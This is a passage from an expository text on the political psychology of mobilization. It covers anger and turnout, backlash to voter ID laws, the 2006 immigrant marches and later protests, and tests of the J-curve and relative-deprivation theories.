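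The difference may arise because angrier people are more likely to say they voted when they didn't. Among people who voted in neither 2016 nor 2018, an estimated 36 percent of the angriest claimed to have voted in 2018, compared with 23 percent of the moderately angry. When Phillips and Plutzer used self-reported turnout instead of voting records, their estimates of the effects of anger and enthusiasm were two to three times as large.

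The cause of the anger may matter too. Half the respondents named something in American politics that made them angry, and the other half named something in the news. In the first group, the angriest people were about 7 percentage points more likely to vote than the moderately angry, and worry made a similar difference. In the second group, anger made almost no difference. The contrast between the groups could be due to chance, but people plausibly act against whatever angered them. For example, someone angry at an insurer about a higher premium may complain to the insurer without thinking of Congress.

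Surveys can't show that anger causes voting, because people who see a large difference between the parties may be both angrier and more likely to vote. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by sending mailings to randomly chosen voters. In Mississippi in 2014, one mailing asked 5,000 people to think of someone in politics they couldn't stand and imagine how happy that person would be if people like themselves didn't vote. Turnout was 26.9 percent among people who received nothing and 1.7 percentage points higher among those who got this mailing. In two Florida special elections in 2019, the same message raised turnout by 1.3 points from 12.6 percent. A standard mailing that compared people's voting records with the average did equally well.

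These experiments show that a message designed to provoke anger can raise turnout, but it is less clear whether anger was the reason. In a follow-up survey of about 2,300 people, the message about a happy opponent produced only 0.15 points more anger, on a scale from 0 to 6, than one about a disappointed opponent. A Mississippi mailing about how happy an admired politician would be if people voted raised turnout by about 1 percentage point, and the data can't rule out that it worked just as well as the message meant to provoke anger. The messages also didn't mention any policy that voters might lose.

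### Anger about voter ID laws

Between 2006 and 2018, 11 states, mostly with Republican majorities, adopted strict ID laws. Under these laws, people without acceptable ID can cast only a provisional ballot, which officials will not count unless the voter returns with ID within a few days. Critics expected turnout to fall, particularly among Democrats, but early studies found little sign of a drop.

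Valentino and Neuner (2017), in *Why the Sky Didn't Fall*, suggested that voter ID laws did keep some people from voting but angered enough other Democrats to offset this. Those Democrats need not have lacked ID themselves, since people can get angry about a threat to a group they belong to. Such anger would not fit a simple account in which people defend only what they personally stand to lose.

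In February 2014 Valentino and Neuner surveyed 750 white Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, strong Democrats scored 0.73 for how angry they would be if ID laws kept eligible people from voting, and strong Republicans scored 0.37. Strong Republicans were angrier about ineligible people trying to vote, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.59 for strong Democrats. Anger about the laws was associated with greater willingness to vote or volunteer among Democrats but not among strong Republicans. Anger about fraud was associated with greater willingness in both parties, and overall this association was about twice as strong as the one for anger about the laws. So supporters of the laws also seem to have reacted to a threat, that illegal votes would dilute their own.

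Fear may also have influenced supporters. PsyPost's *Fear causes Whites high in implicit racism to be more supportive* (2016) describes a study in which fear increased support for voter ID laws among white people with strong automatic biases against Black people. This finding concerns opinion and does not show whether frightened supporters acted on it.

In June 2014 Valentino and Neuner recruited 750 people online and gave each of them one of five invented news articles about the coming midterms. The table shows how angry the articles made them, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

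| Article | Everyone | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout and campaign money, no mention of ID | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Voters will need to follow new ID rules | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| The rules may stop eligible people from voting | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| The rules will hit Black voters hardest | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| The rules prevent fraud | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The participants then said whether they were likely to vote, attend political events, donate or volunteer, and how much they would give. Democrats who had read that the rules would affect Black voters most scored 0.08 higher on these questions than Democrats who had read the article that did not mention ID laws, equivalent to less than half of one activity out of five. The same article had no significant effect on the other participants.

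Valentino and Neuner estimated that anger accounted for 44 percent of the increase among Democrats. This estimate is less certain than the increase itself because they randomly assigned the articles, not the anger. An article about disenfranchisement may also convince readers that the election will be close or that more is at stake, and either belief could raise both their anger and their interest in voting. They did find that the articles had not changed people's support for the laws or their beliefs about how common fraud is. They also warned that the anger might fade while the ID requirements stayed in place.

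### What happened to turnout

An offsetting surge of angry voters is needed as an explanation only if the laws would otherwise have noticeably reduced turnout. In *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters*, Cantoni and Pons (2019) looked for both effects in records covering nearly all American adults from 2008 to 2018. They compared the change in turnout in states that adopted strict laws with the change in other states over the same years.

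In their 2021 revision, the model that controls for most other factors estimates that the laws lowered turnout by 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. A comparison of neighboring counties across state borders ruled out a fall of more than half a point. Relative to white turnout, nonwhite turnout fell by at most 0.5 points or rose by at most 3.2.

Those figures combine any direct harm from the laws with any reaction against them, so they can't be used to measure either one separately. Cantoni and Pons looked for other signs of a backlash. They found no significant rise in campaign donations in states with strict laws, or in an index of other activities including attending political meetings, volunteering and putting up campaign signs. If the laws had made many people angry enough to vote, at least some of them would probably have done these things too.

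Campaigns responded to the ID laws, and nonwhite voters became 4.7 percentage points more likely to report that a campaign had contacted them. Earlier experiments suggest that about 15 doorstep conversations produce one additional vote, so the extra contact might have raised nonwhite turnout by about 0.3 percentage points (4.7 ÷ 15). That increase could have offset only a small drop in turnout caused directly by the laws.

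The simplest explanation is that the direct effect was small. Estimates of the share of eligible voters without accepted ID range from 5 to 19 percent, depending on the state, but many of these people had rarely voted before, and others could get an ID in time. Valentino and Neuner themselves cite a survey of registered voters in three states in which only 1.2 percent lacked adequate ID.

Hispanic turnout rose by 2 to 3 percentage points under the strict laws, which is harder to explain. Campaigns contacted about 5 percent more of these voters, but given the usual effect of contact on turnout, that would account for only a third of a point. The rest might reflect anger about the laws or unusually effective campaigning. It might also be chance, since Cantoni and Pons examined several groups and the others showed no clear change.

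A more direct threat does seem to have mobilized some Hispanic voters. In *Does threatening their franchise make registered voters more likely to participate?*, Biggers and Smith (2018) studied people whom officials had threatened to purge from the voter rolls before abandoning the plan. Cantoni and Pons report that the threat raised turnout considerably, particularly among Hispanics. Biggers and Smith explain this by psychological reactance, the idea that people value a freedom more when someone tries to take it away, even if they have seldom used it.

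Reactance theory predicts much the same as loss aversion, but it gives more weight to whether someone is trying to take the thing away. That may help explain why so few older Americans defended the little-used hospital coverage that Congress repealed in 1989. A purge of the voter rolls, by contrast, singles out particular people, who then have an official to be angry with. An ID law falls somewhere in between, because it applies to everyone and most voters can comply by showing an ID they already carry.

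Telling people about an ID requirement seems to have had little effect. In a 2014 field experiment that Valentino and Neuner describe, Jack Citrin, Donald Green and Morris Levy found no evidence that notices about the requirements reduced turnout, and no significant backlash. Endres and Panagopoulos (2021) point out that many people don't know or misunderstand their state's rules, so campaigns to inform voters could hide some of the harm the rules would otherwise do. Such campaigns can help people vote without making anyone angry.

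### Race and the use of anger

Valentino and Neuner surveyed only white people in their first study and expected that Black Americans, as the laws' main targets, would be even angrier. Davin Phoenix's *The Anger Gap* (2019) gives reasons to doubt this. Phoenix found in decades of survey data that Black Americans generally reported less anger about politics than white Americans did, and that anger did less to increase their participation.

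Phoenix attributes the gap partly to expectations. People who have learned to expect little from the government are less surprised when it treats them badly. This fits Kőszegi and Rabin's account, in which expectations set the reference point. Black Americans also face a stigma that white Americans do not, because others are quicker to see their anger as threatening. In appraisal theories, anger depends on feeling able to act, and someone who expects to be punished for showing anger has less reason to feel able to act.

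Anger may also lead to different kinds of action. According to Phillips and Plutzer, Phoenix found that anger and enthusiasm led people of color to take part in politics in ways other than voting, whereas they led white people to vote. In a 2018 article, Antoine Banks, Ismail White and Brian McKenzie also studied how anger influences the actions Black Americans take to reduce racial inequality. In North Carolina, the Moral Mondays movement, many of whose organizers came from Black churches and the civil rights group NAACP, held demonstrations and acts of civil disobedience against voter ID rules and redistricting. Cantoni and Pons's results do not rule out a backlash through protests like these, which neither turnout records nor their index of political activity would capture.

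Hope may be a better motivator for people who expect little. In surveys of presidential elections from 1980 to 2012, Black partisans who felt hopeful about their party's candidate were more likely to vote, while hope made little or no difference among white partisans. *Emotive participants?*, a study of Belgian voters around the 2019 elections, found that the people inclined to protest were those who felt both anger and hope strongly. This fits appraisal theories if hope reflects a belief that protest could work.

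### Anger after a defeat

Losing an election also costs people political influence, at least until the next one. Winning seems to have the opposite emotional effect. *Do elections affect political anger* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) reports that in Austria in 2017, supporters of the far-right Freedom Party became less angry and anxious, and more hopeful, as the count showed it finishing a strong third. An election's result can therefore change how angry people are, which is another reason to be careful with surveys that link anger to voting.

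In *Angry losers?*, Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris (2026) tested whether anger about a defeat makes people more willing to break democratic rules. After the 2022 midterms and the 2024 presidential election, they showed supporters of a losing party a news article that included other people's angry or worried reactions. Reading the angry reactions raised the share of Democrats who felt very or extremely angry from 14 to 24 percent in 2022 and from 44 to 54 percent in 2024. But it did not increase support for political violence or reduce support for democratic norms.

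Assigning one emotion at random also proved hard. In 2022, the articles also increased disgust and reduced enthusiasm. In 2024, about 70 percent of Democrats were already very worried, and reading about other people's worry did not increase that share. The comparison group that year read about the same defeat without the reactions, so the result reflects the effect of a little extra anger, not of the defeat itself. Lawall and colleagues did not ask whether people planned to vote, donate or protest, so anger could still have affected ordinary participation.

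One of their questions about norms was whether a party's politicians should draw congressional districts to elect as many of their own side as possible. Extra anger did not make people more favorable to breaking such norms overall. The following summer, at President Trump's urging, Texas Republicans redrew their state's map to win up to five more House seats, and dozens of Democratic legislators left the state for two weeks to delay the vote. California Democrats responded with Proposition 50, which replaced an independent commission's map with one intended to win them about as many seats. Nearly two-thirds of voters approved it in November 2025.

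California had lost no seats, but Democrats there could see their party losing influence in Congress. They also had an opponent to blame and a way to retaliate on the ballot. According to appraisal theories, anger should lead to action under these conditions. The result can't show how much anger contributed, because party leaders had put the measure on the ballot and campaigned hard for it. Many supporters probably saw it as a fair response to Texas and would have rejected the same map a year earlier.

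## Protest under threat: the immigrant marches of 2006

In the spring of 2006, millions of people in the United States marched against a bill that would have made it a felony to live in the country without legal status. Many of those with the most to lose could not vote, and their protests are among the best-known American examples of mobilization by threat. But Congress was also considering whether to let millions of unauthorized immigrants become citizens. The marchers therefore faced both a possible loss and a possible gain, and it is hard to say which motivated them.

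### Openings and threats

Sociologists have two theories about when people protest, and they seem to conflict. According to the first, which dominated research in the 1980s and 1990s, people protest when the political system opens up, for instance when elites fall out with each other or the police become less violent, because those who have had a grievance for years then see a chance of success. According to the second, people protest when conditions are about to get worse. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida, 2019) describes how research on threat caught up from the late 1990s onward.

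In *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978), the sociologist Charles Tilly put expected gains and losses into one model. He rated the change a group expects on a scale from −1, the complete destruction of its interests, to +1, their complete realization, and multiplied this by the probability of the change. In the simplest version, only the size of the product matters, so a 50 percent chance of losing 0.4 would lead to as much collective action as a 50 percent chance of gaining 0.4.

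Tilly thought threats probably produce more action than opportunities, for several reasons. People can usually respond to a threat with routines they already have. European villagers knew how to gather their neighbors and chase away a tax collector, but found it much harder to send a delegation to the capital to ask for lower taxes. People also tend to treat a threat to one of their interests as a sign that others are in danger, but are slower to generalize from an opportunity. And they value what they have more highly when someone tries to take it, so losing common land matters more to villagers than gaining the same amount.

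Only the argument about common land resembles loss aversion, and Tilly called all of this hypotheses, not established truths.

In this model, a group can act only as far as its existing organization and resources allow, so even a severe threat may produce little protest among people who have neither. Tilly added that rebels respond to another group making a claim that would violate their established rights, not to deprivation in general. A bill in Congress is such a claim, but inflation can erode a minimum wage without anyone making one.

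Goldstone and Tilly (2001), in *Threat (and Opportunity)*, distinguished the harm people expect if they do nothing, which gives them a reason to act, from the harm they risk by protesting, which gives them a reason not to. They used South Africa in the 1980s to show that threat and opportunity can grow together. Black trade unions had become legal and foreign support was growing, but local councils were raising rents and evicting tenants. Protest accelerated even though the government declared a state of emergency in 1985. An analyst could have used the case to support either tradition by looking only at the evictions or only at the legal unions.

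### Organizations from a more open time

El Salvador offers a way to reconcile the two traditions. In the late 1960s its military government allowed more political freedom, which let people found labor, educational and church organizations. In the 1970s these became the basis of a mass movement that protested under a repressive government. By 1979–1980 the country had the largest wave of disruptive protest in Latin America, according to Almeida (2005).

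In *Multi-Sectoral Coalitions and Popular Movement Participation*, Almeida found that former participants who had been motivated by state repression and had ties to organizations in several sectors protested more. The sample included only people who had joined the movement, so it can't show how many others the same repression frightened into staying home. Repression also motivates protest only up to a point. By the early 1980s, the government's forces had killed so many people that open protest largely gave way to civil war.

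In democracies too, people seem to need organizations to mobilize against threats. Almeida found that Central American municipalities with more universities, labor associations, opposition parties and similar institutions were more likely to join protests against free-market reforms. In the United States, workers resisted economic restructuring more strongly in states with stronger unions. Even the Occupy Wall Street encampments of 2011, whose participants prided themselves on having no leaders, benefited from nearby universities where activists could meet.

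These comparisons help explain why many threats come to nothing, even if people in every town mind the loss equally.

### The House bill and the marches

The House of Representatives passed H.R. 4437 in December 2005. Living in the country without authorization was generally a civil violation, which could lead to deportation but not a prison sentence. The bill would have made it a felony. It would also have allowed up to five years in prison for anyone who knowingly helped an unauthorized immigrant stay in the country, which worried priests, teachers and relatives who were citizens themselves.

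The reference point is unusually clear in this case. Unauthorized immigrants already lived with the risk of deportation, and the bill would have made their position worse. The threat also came from a specific bill that had already passed one chamber of Congress.

Large crowds marched in Chicago on March 10 and in Los Angeles on March 25, where the police estimated half a million people. Coordinated marches followed in dozens of cities on April 10, and on May 1 organizers asked immigrants to stay away from work and shops. *Rising to the Challenge*, a draft conference paper by Cruz Nichols, reports estimates for February to May that total between 3.5 and 5.1 million marchers at nearly 400 demonstrations in more than 160 cities. This total adds up the crowds at each demonstration, so someone who marched in March, April and May is counted three times.

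Spanish-language radio let organizers cheaply reach people who weren't on any activist's mailing list. In Los Angeles, popular morning hosts who normally competed for listeners urged them to march, wear white and carry American flags. The Catholic Church had followers and meeting places in immigrant neighborhoods, and the proposed penalties for helping immigrants gave it its own reason to object. Cardinal Roger Mahony of Los Angeles said he would tell his priests to disobey such a law. Unions with many immigrant members supplied money, marshals and experienced organizers.

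Some of these networks already existed. In 2003, unions and their allies had organized "freedom rides," which sent busloads of immigrant workers across the country to campaign for legal status. The 2006 marches tended to take place where the freedom rides had been, according to research that Almeida reviews. In four low-income cities in California's Central Valley, the protests also lasted longer where activist organizations were already denser. Organizers' contacts from the freedom rides, which had sought a gain, became useful for resisting a loss.

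Instead of passing the House bill, the Senate passed its own in May 2006, which would have let many unauthorized immigrants apply for legal status. The two chambers did not reach an agreement, and neither bill became law. By May 1, 2007, crowds were far smaller in most cities, although the Senate was about to debate legalization again. Threat thus seems to explain the timing of the marches better than the opportunity to gain legal status does.

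However, the government had also stepped up workplace raids by then, which made it riskier to be visible. The political scientist Chris Zepeda-Millán, whose 2017 book is a major study of the marches, distinguishes raids from bills. People have time to organize before a bill harms them, but a raid has already taken workers away and frightened their neighbors. According to *How to Sound the Alarms* (Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz 2020), he also argues that people mobilize more easily against a threat from one source than from many. After 2006 there was no longer a single bill to defeat, and the threats came from employers, local governments and federal officers.

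Many marchers in 2006 called for legal status as well as the defeat of the House bill, so the marches were not purely defensive. Someone who had lived without papers for ten years might have marched mainly because Congress was finally discussing a way to get them. Turnout figures don't show how many people marched for this reason and how many marched because they feared prison.

### A threat and a hope in one message

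Vanessa Cruz Nichols (2016) tried to separate the two in an online survey experiment with 1,001 Latino adults in May and June 2016. The experiment tested the common belief among activists that a threat is enough to shake people out of apathy.

Participants read one of four texts. The threat message was an alert from an immigration reform group about a Senate proposal to end birthright citizenship for the children of undocumented parents. The opportunity message described a proposal to give undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship. A third text described both proposals, and the control was an article about smartphone messaging apps. The alerts told readers that the Senate would vote within the week and asked them to act. The table shows the effects, relative to the control, that Cruz Nichols could distinguish from zero.

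| Outcome | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent an electronic postcard to their senators | None | None | +10 percentage points |
| Likelihood of joining a march (0–100) | None | None | +5 |
| Likelihood of talking about politics (0–100) | None | None | +7 |
| Likelihood of volunteering (0–100) | None | None | None |
| Likelihood of voting (0–100) | None | −5 | None |

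The postcard is the most useful measure because participants actually sent it. On that measure, the combined message also did better than either message alone. The effect on marching was significant only at the 10 percent level.

Cruz Nichols argues that a warning alone can leave people feeling helpless, and that a goal to work toward makes the effort seem worthwhile. This argument resembles Levine and Kline's explanation of why talk of harm reduced petition signatures. But sending a postcard took so little effort that nearly two-thirds of all participants did it, so the experiment is weak evidence about who would risk losing a job to march.

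A simpler explanation is that people who read about two proposals had two things to write to their senators about. Cruz Nichols checked this in a later online test where every political message covered two issues and was the same length. The combined message still did better. The loss and the gain in the proposals were also not equal in size. Ending birthright citizenship would harm future children, while a path to citizenship would help people already in the country, and readers may have thought one proposal more likely to pass.

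A second experiment, in the fall of 2017, supports the theory less well. Participants wrote about something in the immigration debate that made them fearful, hopeful or both, while a control group wrote about something relaxing. In the full sample, combining fear and hope had no clear effect on any activity, while fear alone increased the number of postcards sent. The combination seemed to make Democrats more willing to take part, mostly at the 10 percent significance level, but had no clear effect on how many postcards they sent. The analysis left out more than a quarter of the 1,351 participants, mainly because they had written almost nothing. If some prompts were harder to answer than others, the remaining groups may not have been comparable.

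The first experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a threat message alone does not necessarily mobilize people, as Miller and Krosnick's letters in Ohio had already suggested. It is weaker evidence that adding hope to the message reliably mobilizes them.

### Losses and deliberate harm

*The Mobilizing Power of Grievances* (Bergstrand, 2014) tests loss aversion in protest more directly, with an experiment that varied whether a grievance involved a loss or a gain, and whether it resulted from someone's action or from a failure to act. People judged grievances about losses to be more unjust, immoral and important. They also reacted with stronger emotions, expected more public support, and were more willing to join a campaign.

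Harm caused by action rather than inaction had similar effects, and it also led people to blame the perpetrator more. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act.

Under the House bill, Congress would have taken something away by passing a law, and the members who voted for it were on record. The frozen minimum wage involved no such act and, for many workers, no obvious loss. The experiment suggests that each of these differences matters, so loss aversion alone can't explain the contrast between the cases. However, the experiment measured only people's stated willingness to act.

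Van Dyke and Soule (2002), in *Structural Social Change and the Mobilizing Effect of Threat*, studied the patriot and militia groups that spread across the United States in the 1990s. Many members distrusted the federal government intensely, and some trained with weapons. Every state had such groups, but states that had lost manufacturing jobs and family farms had more of them. An analysis of 300 counties confirmed the pattern.

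This study has an advantage over studies of a single protest wave because it also includes places where few people organized. But it counts organizations in places, so it can't show that the people who joined were the ones who had lost jobs or farms. A shop owner might have joined because the town was declining, or because a neighbor with few other prospects had started a group. It is also puzzling that these groups organized against the federal government, since manufacturing jobs disappear largely because of private companies' decisions and competition from abroad. A loss can apparently lead people to mobilize against someone who did not directly cause it.

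### The raids of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration's immigration raids provoked large protests, contrary to what one would expect from Zepeda-Millán's distinction between raids and bills. In June 2025, crowds gathered in Los Angeles within hours of workplace raids there. President Trump sent in about 4,000 National Guard troops and 700 Marines over the governor's objections, and demonstrations spread to other cities.

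On June 14, opponents of the administration held "No Kings" protests across the country. The Crowd Counting Consortium, whose researchers collect estimates of attendance, put the total at between 2 and 5 million. The 2006 marches drew a similar total, but over a whole spring. Immigration enforcement was only one of the protesters' many complaints about Trump, so we can't tell from this total how many people came because of the raids.

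The protesters in 2025 were also different from those in 2006. The sociologist Dana Fisher surveyed participants in No Kings protests and found that the crowds were mostly white and highly educated, so few of them can have feared deportation. Immigrants may have been less willing to answer surveys in 2025, but the surveys would have had to miss a great many of them for the crowds to have resembled those of 2006.

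A similar pattern appeared in Minneapolis in January 2026, after an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good, an American citizen, during a large federal operation. Later that month, tens of thousands of people marched through the city in bitter cold, and many businesses closed for the day in support. Meanwhile, immigrants in the area were staying away from work, school and shops.

Zepeda-Millán's distinction may therefore hold for the people a raid directly threatens, even though it fails for others. Raids make it dangerous for an unauthorized immigrant to join a protest, but an American citizen who protests after seeing a video of a raid takes a much smaller risk. The president alone was also clearly responsible for the raids of 2025 and 2026, whereas the threats after 2006 were scattered, so people had a common target even without a bill.

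Like the people who gave to immigrants' legal aid after the 2016 election, most of these marchers were probably not protecting a benefit of their own. But some may have had relatives or employees to defend, and others may have felt they were losing a safe neighborhood or limits on presidential power.

### The threats nobody marched against

Researchers have mostly studied threats that led to protest. Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz argue that the literature on Latino politics relies too heavily on 2006 and on California in the mid-1990s, when anti-immigrant ballot measures prompted more people to naturalize and vote. Theories based on these peaks in mobilization predict more of it than usually occurs.

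Studying only the marches that took place can make threats seem more powerful than they are. Suppose immigrants face 200 threatening proposals and 50 promising ones, and a tenth of each lead to marches. The two kinds of proposal are equally likely to mobilize people. But because there are more threats, a researcher who studies only the marches will find 20 against threats and five for opportunities, and may conclude that threats are four times as powerful.

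Threats that did not lead to mass protest are easy to find. Members of Congress introduced bills to end birthright citizenship in every session from 1993 to at least 2010, as Cruz Nichols notes, without setting off marches like those of 2006. Tilly's model can account for this because these bills had little chance of passing, whereas the House had already approved H.R. 4437. But testing that explanation would require knowing beforehand how likely people thought each bill was to pass.

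Threats can also drive people out of public life. Cruz Nichols and Garibaldo Valdéz describe "cautious citizenship", in which even Latinos born in the United States avoid doctors, teachers and the police to protect relatives from questions about immigration status. The same people may still join a protest, where they are harder to single out. Among Arab Americans in the Detroit area, those who reported moderate fear were more likely to protest than those who reported very little or a great deal. A study that compared only calm and threatened places would average these reactions together and could find no effect.

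Local politics would allow a better test. After 2005, nearly 370 American local governments proposed or adopted policies on undocumented immigrants, some restrictive and some welcoming. Researchers could take the full list of proposals, including those that drew no response, and rate how much each would have changed immigrants' lives and how likely it was to pass. They could then count the protests, petitions and speakers at hearings that followed each proposal.

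## Disappointed expectations and revolt: the J-curve and its tests

The marchers of 2006 were fighting a bill that would have made their lives worse. Other uprisings are harder to explain by loss aversion because they followed years of improvement. In 1962 the political scientist James C. Davies proposed that revolutions are most likely when conditions improve for a long time and then suddenly get worse. People come to expect more during the good years, so the setback leaves them with far less than they expected. His J-curve theory has failed most of its tests. The broader idea that people resent having less than they think they should have has done better, though it predicts protest only modestly.

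### Tocqueville, then Marx

Alexis de Tocqueville made part of this argument in 1856, when he observed in his history of the French Revolution that discontent was greatest in the parts of France where life had improved most. He thought a harsh government was in most danger when it eased its rule and raised hopes it could not meet. Davies took Marx to hold the opposite view, that workers would revolt as they grew poorer. *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots* (Miller, Bolce and Halligan, 1977) explains that Davies reconciled the two views by putting them in sequence, with improvement first and decline second.

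On a graph, the line for what people get climbs slowly and then drops, like an upside-down J, while the line for what they expect keeps climbing. Davies thought people would tolerate a small gap between the lines but not a large one. In the invented example below, living standards rise by 5 points a year for ten years and then fall by 10 points a year, while expectations rise by 5 points a year throughout.

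| Year | What people get | What they expect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| 5 | 125 | 130 | 5 |
| 10 | 150 | 155 | 5 |
| 11 | 140 | 160 | 20 |
| 12 | 130 | 165 | 35 |

In year 12, people are still 30 percent better off than at the start, but the gap is seven times as large. In a country where living standards had stayed at 100, people might expect nothing more and feel no gap.

However, a revolt in year 12 would not prove that expectations matter. People have also lost 20 points since year 10, so they would feel a loss even if they compared their lives only with the recent past. A plateau would be a better test, because if living standards had stayed at 150, people would feel a loss only if they compared them with the 165 they had expected.

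### Dorr's Rebellion

One of Davies's main cases was a small revolt in Rhode Island in 1842. The state still used its royal charter of 1663, which largely limited the vote to men who owned land. Its textile mills had grown quickly in the early 19th century and brought many landless workers into the towns. A slump followed in the years before the revolt, so the case fit Davies's pattern of a rise followed by a fall.

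In 1841 reformers in Rhode Island wrote their own constitution, and nearly 14,000 men voted for it in an unofficial referendum. Their candidate for governor, Thomas Dorr, tried to seize the state arsenal the following May, but his cannon failed to fire. The state put down the revolt and soon gave more men the vote.

The slump may help explain the timing of the revolt, but it can't explain why Rhode Island was the place, because mill towns in Massachusetts and Connecticut went through the same depression. Most white men there could already vote. Dorr's followers demanded that right, not work or higher wages. If they felt deprived, the rights of men in neighboring states are a more likely reference point than their own past earnings.

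Nobody surveyed Rhode Islanders about their expectations in 1842. According to Pettigrew's *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (2015), Davies had to infer them from economic conditions and regretted relying on "crude indices" such as strikes and employment rates.

The United States after 1929 had a much clearer rise and fall but no revolution. Davies attributed this partly to the federal government's vigorous response to the Depression from 1933, which made the government harder to blame. This explanation is reasonable, but it depends on whom people hold responsible, which is not part of the curve. Two countries could therefore have identical curves but only one of them have a revolution.

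### Deprived compared with whom?

The J-curve is one version of a broader idea, relative deprivation, which is resentment at having less than one believes one is entitled to, by comparison with others, the past or expectations. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer introduced the term in 1949 to explain why airmen in surveys of American soldiers were less satisfied with their chances of promotion than military policemen, even though airmen rose through the ranks much faster. He reasoned that soldiers compared themselves with their own colleagues, and an airman saw many colleagues overtake him.

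In 1966 the British sociologist W. G. Runciman distinguished personal deprivation from deprivation felt on behalf of a group. A woman who thinks she is underpaid may look for a second job, but if she thinks women in general are underpaid, she has a reason to join a campaign.

Ted Robert Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) applied relative deprivation to political violence and described three ways a gap can open between expectations and conditions. Conditions can worsen while expectations stay the same, expectations can rise while conditions stay the same, or conditions can worsen while expectations are still rising, as in the J-curve. Only the second case, such as a plateau, can show whether people's reference point is their expectations or the status quo.

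Unlike a loss in prospect theory, relative deprivation requires a sense of unfairness. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, point out that people who fall short of a standard are unlikely to feel resentful if they think the shortfall is fair. A saleswoman who expected a bonus but missed her target may be disappointed without feeling wronged.

### The riots of the 1960s

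Davies also applied his curve to the 1960s riots in Black neighborhoods of American cities. He divided average family income by average years of schooling, and compared the result for nonwhite Americans with that for the whole population. The nonwhite figure rose from 57.5 percent of the national one in 1940 to about 86 percent in the early 1950s, then fell to about 74 percent. This looks somewhat like a J-curve, but the fall came about a decade too early. Davies argued that it took later violence in the South to turn the frustration into riots.

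Miller and colleagues showed that the measure, income per year of schooling, was misleading because it tends to be higher for people with little schooling, even though they earn less. A man with six years of schooling who earns $3,000 scores 500, while a man with 16 years who earns $7,000 scores about 438. When Miller and colleagues recalculated the measure from surveys of individuals, Black heads of household scored slightly higher than white ones in four of seven years. These scores imply that white Americans were the more frustrated group in those years, which is implausible.

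The same surveys asked people whether their finances were better than a year earlier and whether they expected them to improve. Miller and colleagues focused on the North, where they said the riots took place.

| Year | Black northerners: finances better | Black northerners: expect improvement | White northerners: finances better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 33% | 60% | 39% |
| 1958 | 21% | 68% | 34% |
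| 1960 | 46% | 54% | 36% |
| 1962 | 21% | 36% | 35% |
| 1964 | 44% | 72% | 48% |
| 1966 | 33% | 37% | 37% |
| 1968 | 32% | 27% | 34% |

If the J-curve explained the riots, the share of Black northerners whose finances were improving should have risen steadily until 1964 and then kept falling. Instead, it went up and down, and it hardly changed between 1966 and 1968, a period that included the deadly Detroit riot of 1967.

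The figures on expectations are even harder to reconcile with the theory, which requires hopes to keep rising after conditions worsen. Between 1964 and 1968, the share of Black northerners who expected improvement fell from 72 to 27 percent. People whose hopes fall that quickly do not have the steadily widening gap that Davies described, although one could argue that the hopes of 1964, the year of the Civil Rights Act, made the following years so bitter.

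Only 52 to 184 Black northerners answered the question about their finances each year. In the smallest sample, the margin of error was at least 11 percentage points, so the drop from 44 to 33 percent after 1964 could be due to chance. The respondents were also ordinary residents, few of whom can have rioted.

Faye Crosby, a psychologist who studied relative deprivation, argued in *Relative Deprivation Revisited* (1979) that Miller and colleagues had misrepresented the theory and measured it badly. Asking people whether their finances have improved doesn't show whether they feel cheated. This objection is a stronger defense of relative deprivation than of the J-curve, which is a claim about rising and falling conditions.

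Miller and colleagues suggested that uncertainty might have contributed to the riots, since Black northerners' answers fluctuated much more than white northerners'. They cited work by Bernard Grofman and Edward Muller, who found the greatest potential for political violence among people who thought their situation was changing, whether for better or worse, and the least among people who saw no change. If that is right, loss aversion can't be the whole explanation, because people who thought their lives were improving should have been calm.

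Some evidence suggests that a mixture of hope and frustration makes riots more likely. *Urban Social Disorders of the 1960s*, a later analysis of state data, cites research by Lieske in which riots were most likely in cities that offered Black residents some opportunities while still discriminating against them. Relative deprivation could explain this, because partial success makes the remaining barriers more frustrating. Another possible explanation is that more open cities give people more room to organize.

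### Is there always enough discontent?

Resource mobilization theorists questioned whether researchers needed to study grievances at all. John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued in 1977 that almost any society has enough discontent to supply a movement with supporters. On this view, constant discontent cannot explain why protest rises and falls from year to year, and protest varies mainly because money, organizers and communication networks vary.

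Historical statistics seemed to count against the J-curve. David Snyder and Charles Tilly found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not follow it. Davies replied that counting every disturbance in a country did not test a theory about revolutions. Snyder and Tilly answered that Davies himself had applied his theory to student protests, draft riots and the Pullman railroad strike. A later study found no relationship between unemployment and political killings in Northern Ireland from 1922 to 1985.

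Pettigrew objects that these studies used national statistics, while relative deprivation is something individuals feel. Unemployment can rise while the people most likely to protest keep their jobs and compare themselves with richer neighbors. He accepts that researchers in the 1960s claimed too much, but thinks relative deprivation still modestly helps explain protest, alongside organization.

The two sides also interpret some of the same evidence differently. Better-off members of disadvantaged groups often protest more than the poorest members. Pettigrew attributes this partly to their having more contact with privileged people, which leads them to make more painful comparisons. A resource mobilization theorist would say that they have more money, schooling and free time. Both explanations are plausible, and a study that records only people's incomes can't distinguish between them.

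### Resentment and taking part

Smith and colleagues published the broadest test of relative deprivation in 2012. They found over 860 potentially relevant studies, but only 210 met their criteria, which included asking individuals directly about a comparison. Those studies covered 186,073 people and outcomes ranging from depression to protest.

The average correlation between feeling deprived and these outcomes was only 0.13. It was 0.23 when researchers used reliable measures, asked how people felt about the difference or whether it was fair, and matched the type of comparison to the outcome. For example, a matched test uses comparisons between groups to predict protest and comparisons between individuals to predict stress. In the nine projects that specifically measured anger or resentment, the correlation was 0.34.

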